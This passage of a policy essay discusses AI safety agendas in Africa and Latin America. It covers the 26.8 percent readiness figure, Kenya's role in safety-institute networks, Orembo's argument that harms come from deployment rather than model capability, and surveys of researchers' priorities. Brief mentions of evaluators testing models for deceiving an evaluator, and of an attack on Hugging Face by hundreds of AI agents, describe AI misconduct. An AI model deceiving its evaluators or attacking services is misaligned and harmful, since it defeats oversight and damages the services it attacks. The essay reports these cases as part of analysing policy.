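| Systemic risk | Lost jobs, environmental damage | The telecoms company MTN gave customer queries to a chatbot, which affected call-centre jobs |

They also treat dependence on foreign companies as a safety risk. Huawei plans to invest $430 million in African data centres. In 2024, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a $1 billion digital programme for Kenya. A government that ran its hospitals and tax office on a foreign company's systems would find it hard to refuse that company's terms.

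In the white paper, Segun and his co-authors write very little about AI safety in the narrow sense. The 2025 international report listed loss of control among malfunctions and biological weapons among malicious uses. They don't discuss biological weapons, and they use "loss of control" only in a heading, above a passage about drones, mercenaries and armed groups that might capture military AI. But they call the risks of frontier models universal and want Africans to be able to test those models.

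Some of the evidence is only loosely related to AI. Rumours hampered the response to Ebola in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018, before convincing fake text was easy to generate. The figures for electronic waste cover all discarded electronics, and Kenya's 840 million "cyber threats" in late 2024 include ordinary attacks. These cases show that African countries are exposed to harms AI could make worse, but not how much harm AI has done. The Ethiopian case is stronger evidence because an AI system failed at the task its owner used it for.

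### Where 26.8 percent comes from

The white paper's best-known figure is that only 26.8 percent of the African states measured (11 of 41) showed concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. It comes from the Global Index on Responsible AI, which the Global Center on AI Governance runs. Researchers for the index counted a country if they found evidence of at least one of three things: government frameworks, government actions, or initiatives by others, such as universities and charities.

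A country could therefore count as active because of one charity's project, even if its government had done nothing. "Concrete" is also a generous description of some of the evidence. Kenya was the only African country with evidence of all three kinds, and part of that evidence was a passage in its Digital Masterplan about the need for a future AI strategy to keep systems safe.

In other ways the figure may be too low. Researchers can miss activity that nobody has put online, and the index covers only November 2021 to November 2023, so it leaves out the national policy framework that South Africa published in 2024. (Later developments there were less encouraging. According to iAfrica's *Lawyers Hub and AFD Report Urges Africa-Europe Reset on AI Governance* (2026), South Africa withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026, after the discovery of AI-generated academic and legal references in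 the text.)

The 26.8 percent figure is thus a rough picture of 2023. The second edition of the index should be a far better guide. The Global Center on AI Governance scheduled it for July 2026, and more than 150 researchers began collecting evidence for it in September 2025.

### Five proposals, and what has happened since

Segun and his co-authors end with five proposals, without a budget for any of them.

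| Proposal | What they want | Related developments |
|---|---|---|
| Human-rights approach | Legal safeguards, and a say for the people affected | Kenya's AI Bill 2026 would create an AI commissioner |
| African AI Safety Institute | A continental body that tests models and advises governments | A university hub in Cape Town, but no continental institute |
| Public understanding of AI | Free courses, school lessons and media campaigns | A free online course with more than 1,000 registrants |
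| Early warning system | Live detection of deepfakes and disinformation, with tests in over 25 African languages | Safety tests in a few languages, but no sign of a continental system |
| African Union forum | A yearly meeting for at least ten years, with an annual report on risks | An expert group, but no sign of a standing forum |

Most of these developments did not result from the white paper. The African Union had already called for a yearly AI safety conference in its strategy and appointed its expert group before the paper appeared. The clearest follow-up to the paper is the African Hub in Cape Town, which the Global Center co-leads. The Hub can do research and train people, but it has no mandate from African governments and no right to inspect AI models.

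The literacy proposal has the best evidence behind it. In a survey of 3,095 South Africans, the Global Center on AI Governance found that about two-thirds had a very limited grasp of what "AI" refers to. The centre planned 200 places on its free online course on responsible AI, and added more when far more people applied. But such a course probably doesn't attract people who have never heard of AI.

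The most worrying proposal is the early warning system, which would scan social media, messaging and radio for "incendiary narratives" in languages that platforms barely monitor. Such a system might have saved lives in Ethiopia. But the white paper also warns that many African leaders don't tolerate opposition and could misuse surveillance, and a government could easily label a protest movement's messages incendiary. The system also couldn't read private encrypted messages unless someone weakened the encryption. A safer version would cover only public posts and send its warnings to journalists and peace groups, whom the white paper lists among the users.

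Tests in more than 25 languages look achievable, since *TukaBench* already covers seven and its language work was cheap. Even 25 is a small share of the more than 2,000 languages documented in Africa, though the largest have many speakers.

### Kenya in the network of safety institutes

Kenya has gone further than any other African country. It was a founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024 and has since changed its name. KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco* lists nine other members, including the United States, Britain, the European Union and Singapore. Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, has called Kenya the only member from the Global South, which is true if Singapore is not counted as part of the Global South.

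The domestic basis for Kenya's membership is less clear. The network's joint tests credit a Kenyan AI safety institute, but according to the white paper, no African country has a dedicated one. Both could be true if a few officials do the work from an existing office. Membership has let Kenyans review Swahili answers and write test tasks, but apparently not run the tests themselves.

Kenya's national AI strategy calls for "AI risk and safety mechanisms", according to the OECD, and the communications regulator has set up a sandbox, a scheme for supervising new AI applications while companies test them. The proposed bill would classify AI systems by risk, as EU law does, and cover deepfakes. The Lawyers Hub, a Nairobi policy organisation, warns that the new commissioner will matter only if the government funds the office from the first day. In December 2025, Kenya also led countries at the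 UN Environment Assembly to adopt the first global resolution linking AI governance to environmental protection, according to The Standard's *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules*. Environmental protection is on the white paper's list, though most safety institutes would consider it outside their remit.

### The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI

Civil society groups have since started their own network, the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which began on 20 February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Its five founders are Digital Futures Lab in India, the Global Center on AI Governance, ITS Rio in Brazil, an AI centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, and the International Innovation Corps. Ten other organisations are members, including the Latin American digital-rights group Derechos Digitales and an AI laboratory at the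 outsourcing company Cognizant.

Urvashi Aneja, who founded Digital Futures Lab, argued at the launch that many countries won't have a safety institute of their own any time soon. Local organisations see AI systems in use, and so can notice risks that a laboratory test would miss. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) records five projects for the first year:

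- tests of how well models work in several languages
- a classification of harms to women, for use in a database of incidents
- guidance for governments that buy AI systems
- better methods of evaluation, starting with effects on jobs
- checks on whether AI tools help doctors and other health workers

A speaker from the Gates Foundation explained why translation alone isn't enough. In some local languages, the phrase for "her waters have broken" literally means "she has thrown away water". A health chatbot that misread the phrase this way could fail to recognise that a woman is in labour. A test made of translated English questions might never include the phrase.

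The project on government buying may prove the most useful, because governments could use the test results to decide what to buy. A health ministry can refuse to pay for a chatbot that fails in the local language, even if it has no influence over the company that trained the model. Losing a contract would penalize a company for being unsafe, and Amir Banifatemi of Cognizant complained at the launch that companies face no such penalty.

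Scale is the main difficulty. Natasha Crampton of Microsoft asked how anyone could extend careful, community-led testing to thousands of languages and keep paying for it, since the tests have to be repeated as models change. Balaraman Ravindran, whose centre in Madras co-founded the network, pointed out that several AI safety networks were starting at once and would need to coordinate. None of the network's five projects is about loss of control or weapons, so it adds people to AI safety in the broad sense but hardly any to the narrower field that studies those risks.

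### The argument from deployment

In July 2026 Liz Orembo set out the case for a different agenda. She works at Research ICT Africa, a policy institute, and sits on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy. Orembo separates model risk, which comes from what a system is able to do, from deployment risk, which comes from how institutions use it. Her argument has roughly five steps:

1. Harm can come from a model's abilities or from the way people and institutions use the model.
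2. For most Africans, the AI harms that already threaten their livelihoods come from its use.
3. Safety institutes mostly test abilities, such as helping with weapons, hacking or deceiving an evaluator.
4. A model can pass all those tests and still do harm where courts, regulators and the press are weak.
5. The agenda therefore misses many African harms, and Africa needs institutions that produce their own evidence.

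Her examples of harmful use are a credit-scoring system that excludes informal workers, a digital identity scheme that citizens can't refuse, an automated welfare system whose decisions can't be appealed, and a medical translation tool that fails in a language nobody tested. All are believable, but she describes types of harm and doesn't count cases or victims. The best-documented example comes from the UN's new scientific panel, which has 40 experts according to UN News (2026). Its preliminary report describes machines that translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides". Her claim that deployment causes most of the harm is probably right for now, since loss of control has not yet harmed people in Nairobi, but nobody seems to have measured deployment's share.

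Her account of the institutes is somewhat out of date. Kenya News Agency reported that the network Kenya joined discussed synthetic content as well as advanced models at its first meeting. The network's later joint tests covered privacy, fraud and Swahili, but they still examined a model's answers to questions, not its use in a welfare office or a bank.

The fourth step is the strongest part of the argument. Suppose a company publishes a report admitting that its credit model is unreliable for people without payslips. In a country with an active regulator and press, that admission may lead to a fine or a scandal. In a country without them, nothing happens, even though most applicants may have no payslips. The same model and disclosure produce very different results, which testing the model alone would not reveal. South Africa's withdrawn policy is a small example. A model invented or garbled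 some of its references, but the harm came because officials published them unchecked.

The two kinds of risk are less distinct than the argument requires. A medical translation tool that fails in Oromo has a defect that a tester in London could find, given the right test, so language failures belong in both categories. Catastrophic risk also depends on deployment. iAfrica's *Africa’s AI Push Needs Authority Limits for Autonomous Agents*, an opinion piece from September 2026, discusses an attack on the company Hugging Face by hundreds of AI agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model. The writer, who helps organisations adopt AI, concludes that a weaker model with broad permissions may be more dangerous in practice than a stronger one in a secure enclosure. African banks and ministries decide which permissions their agents get, so they can act directly on this part of the frontier agenda.

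Few countries in Africa or in Latin America and the Caribbean take part in the international bodies that write rules for AI. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 48 of 54 African countries and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean belonged to none. Seats on international bodies are now easier to get. In *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?*, Munga (2026) reports that African officials form the largest group of policymakers on a new UN-backed commission on AI, but notes that its predecessor made more than 70 recommendations on broadband, yet only 36 percent of Africans use the internet.

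Orembo is right that a seat is of little use without evidence to bring to it. She proposes one regional institute under the African Union, because most countries couldn't staff their own. Testers could instead work inside bodies that already have legal powers, such as data protection authorities. Thirty-nine African countries have a working one, up from fewer than ten in 2015. An authority with two people who could test a credit model might do more for a rejected borrower than a continental institute that can only publish reports. The two approaches would work well together if the institute wrote the tests and the national authorities used them.

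### Does catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Orembo calls the fear of deceptive or uncontrollable models legitimate, but other critics, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, argue that talk of human extinction does damage because it draws attention, money and legitimacy away from people whom AI systems already harm. In Gebru's best-known research, which concerns one such harm, she and Joy Buolamwini found that facial-analysis software misjudged the gender of 0.8 percent of light-skinned men and 34.7 percent of dark-skinned women.

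The displacement claim is true only if the money spent on catastrophic risk would otherwise have gone to present harms. There is little sign of that in the cases covered here. If Open Philanthropy hadn't funded Condor Camp, it would most likely have funded research on catastrophic risk elsewhere. The Canadian and British development money behind the African Hub comes from budgets that were never likely to fund work on loss of control.

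The claim is more convincing for officials' attention, which is harder to expand. If a ministry has only two people who understand AI, sending them both to a meeting on frontier models means they miss one on credit scoring held the same day. Shared publications also have limited space. A government that reads only the *International AI Safety Report*, for example, will learn less about bias and privacy from the 2026 edition than from the previous one.

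Attention to catastrophe can also bring resources to other subjects. The network of safety institutes grew out of a summit on frontier risks, and Kenya got its safety evaluations in Swahili through that network. The white paper and the Global South network both describe their work as safety, a word that governments began to take seriously largely because of the fear of advanced systems. Interest in catastrophic risks could displace work on other subjects, but it has also created some opportunities for that work, and nobody has established which effect is larger in these regions.

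### Three replies to the broad agenda

One reply is that a catastrophe would reach every country. An engineered virus released in Europe would soon reach Lagos, where hospitals have fewer beds and less oxygen. The white paper also calls frontier risks universal, but says their effects will be unequal. Its 25 authors include Cecil Abungu, Sumaya Nur Adan and Joanna Wiaterek, who have all written about advanced AI as a danger to poorer countries, so the two camps overlap more than the dispute suggests.

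A risk can threaten everyone and still be a poor research topic for someone who can't affect it. A student in Accra has no access to an unreleased model and little chance of changing how a company in California trains the next one. She could do more to help Ghana prepare, for example by studying how a hospital or bank there would cope with an AI-assisted attack. Such preparation would reduce the damage from a catastrophe and also help with ordinary outbreaks and fraud.

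Another reply is that an agenda covering everything from deepfakes to electronic waste will lose focus. This is a fair objection to the proposed African institute, which is meant to test models, study risks, advise governments, fight disinformation and represent Africa abroad. An institute with ten staff couldn't do all of that well, and environment ministries know more about waste. A Brazilian who works on the effects of AI similarly complained that Brazil's debate mixes AI regulation, misinformation and social-media rules so thoroughly that it is hard to find a specific task to help with.

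The narrow agenda also combines disparate subjects, including biology, hacking and the inner workings of neural networks. A practical limit would be to include only harms where a regulator would learn something new by testing an AI system. This would include credit scoring, medical translation and election deepfakes, but exclude water use and most of the waste problem. ILINA's latest list of research topics is narrower, covering only harms that would not occur without frontier AI.

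The last reply is that the two agendas overlap on "gradual disempowerment", the slow loss of human influence that was one of the Cape Town fellowship's themes. Governments listen to citizens partly because they need their work and taxes. If AI does more of the work, governments need citizens less, and citizens lose influence. The 2026 map of Latin American safety work points out that this resembles an old regional complaint, that countries which depend on foreign technology slowly lose the ability to decide for themselves. Both concerns apply when a call-centre worker in Nairobi loses her job to a chatbot run from abroad.

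The two worries are similar, but they can call for opposite policies. Dependence moves power from poor countries to rich companies and governments, which are still run by people, while gradual disempowerment moves it away from people altogether. A national data centre with a national model would help with dependence, but it would not keep people involved in decisions. It could even worsen disempowerment if the government used the model to replace its own staff.

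### Join, build or remake

The same map describes three approaches that Latin Americans take to AI safety. Some join the laboratories, think tanks and fellowships of the main hubs and work on the existing agenda. Others build in parallel, as LatamGPT most clearly does, because they believe a country can't shape a technology it doesn't possess. A third group reshapes what it imports. The Brazilian who made the map prefers this third approach and calls it *antropofagia*, or cannibalism, after the modernist writers of the 1920s who wanted Brazil to devour European culture and turn it into something of its own.

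MiJaBench, the hate-speech benchmark from Goiás, is the map's main example of reshaping, because the team rebuilt a standard test method around Brazilian material. By contrast, according to the map, AI bills across Latin America copy the EU's rules on risky uses. None of the bills sets a threshold for computing power or addresses loss of control, and the map finds no government in the region running a working safety institute. Two Brazilian organisations, CEBRI and ITS Rio, have proposed one suited to a country that adopts frontier models without developing them, but it has no mandate or budget yet.

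A reader who had done a similar analysis for people starting their careers in Chile disagreed about where to work. The reader said that Chileans strongly prefer local projects but usually can't make a strong case for those projects' impact, and that most of the best openings are in the United States, China, Britain or the European Union.

This is probably good advice for someone who wants to prevent a catastrophe and is able to move. The companies that build frontier models are nearly all in the United States or China, and the institutes with early access to those models are in rich countries. But the advice assumes that the person can get a visa and one of a small number of jobs. It is also based on averages, while the applicant's decision should depend on what difference one more person would make. A capable Chilean may be one of several hundred applicants for a post in London, and someone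 nearly as good would otherwise get it. The same person may be the only one in Santiago able to advise a senator on frontier models.

The best place to work also depends on which harms a person thinks matter most, and this explains much of the disagreement about where to work. For someone who wants to stop a welfare system from cutting off people who are entitled to help, for example, the best opportunity is in the country that runs the system.

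### What researchers themselves would choose

Both sides tend to speak for "the Global South", but there is very little evidence on what its researchers want to study. The closest to a regional comparison is the UN's Risk Global Pulse Check from May 2024, which surveyed 348 experts from 68 countries. Half were nationals of Western countries, which in UN practice include Turkey and Israel. Of the rest, 130 came from Africa and the Asia-Pacific region combined, and 30 from Latin America and the Caribbean.

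The experts rated their concern about 14 kinds of harm and said how fast they expected AI to spread. Forty-one percent of those outside the Western group thought adoption would accelerate substantially over the next 18 months, compared with 28 percent of those in it. In a random sample, a gap that large would appear by chance only about 1 percent of the time. The gap fits Orembo's argument, because people who expect the institutions around them to adopt AI quickly have good reason to worry about how those institutions will use it.

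The survey's sample wasn't random, though. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI and its supporting office started with their own contacts and added people suggested by the first respondents or regional networks. About three-quarters of respondents in both groups said they had expertise in the politics, law or ethics of AI or technology, and fewer than 40 percent in training or developing AI. Thirty-eight of the 173 non-Western nationals lived in Western countries. The survey also measured worry rather than research priorities. A person may be very worried about job losses but think economists should study them.

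AI Impacts, an American research group, has run larger surveys on advanced AI. It recruits people who have published at leading machine-learning venues, so its results mostly reflect countries with many such authors. They are a poor guide to the priorities of lecturers and students in cities like Kampala or Recife.

The choices people make inside programmes are even harder to interpret, because programmes attract people who already share their focus. Suppose a country has 1,000 AI researchers, of whom 200 care most about catastrophe and 800 about present harms. A fellowship on catastrophic risk attracts 10 percent of the first group and 1 percent of the second. That gives it 20 fellows from the first group and 8 from the second, so 71 percent of its fellows put catastrophe first. A digital-rights institute that recruits in the same way gets 80 people who care most about present harms and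 2 who care most about catastrophe. Each programme could honestly report that the local researchers it recruited mostly agree with it, although only 20 percent of the country's researchers put catastrophe first.

Most money for AI research in Kenya comes from foreign grants and multinational companies, according to the International Science Council (2026), so a Kenyan researcher who wants a salary usually has to propose work that a foreign funder will pay for. The choice of topic therefore reflects the funder's priorities as much as the researcher's. This applies equally to ILINA's fellows and to staff at institutes that depend on development grants. Hackathon entries similarly reflect the organisers' priorities, since the organisers set the tracks and choose the judges.

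Programmes can also change which risks people worry about. Someone who spends three months reading about deceptive models will probably worry about them more by the end, while spending that time with women harmed by deepfakes will raise a different concern. A survey of alumni can't separate this effect from selection unless participants answered the same questions before the programme began.

A better survey would not be expensive. Researchers could ask everyone at a general machine-learning meeting, such as the Deep Learning Indaba in Africa, to divide an imaginary grant of $100,000 among ten topics from both agendas. The top of the form could name a funder associated with catastrophic risk for a random half of respondents, and a development agency for the other half. The difference between the two halves' answers would show how much people adjust their stated priorities to suit the funder.
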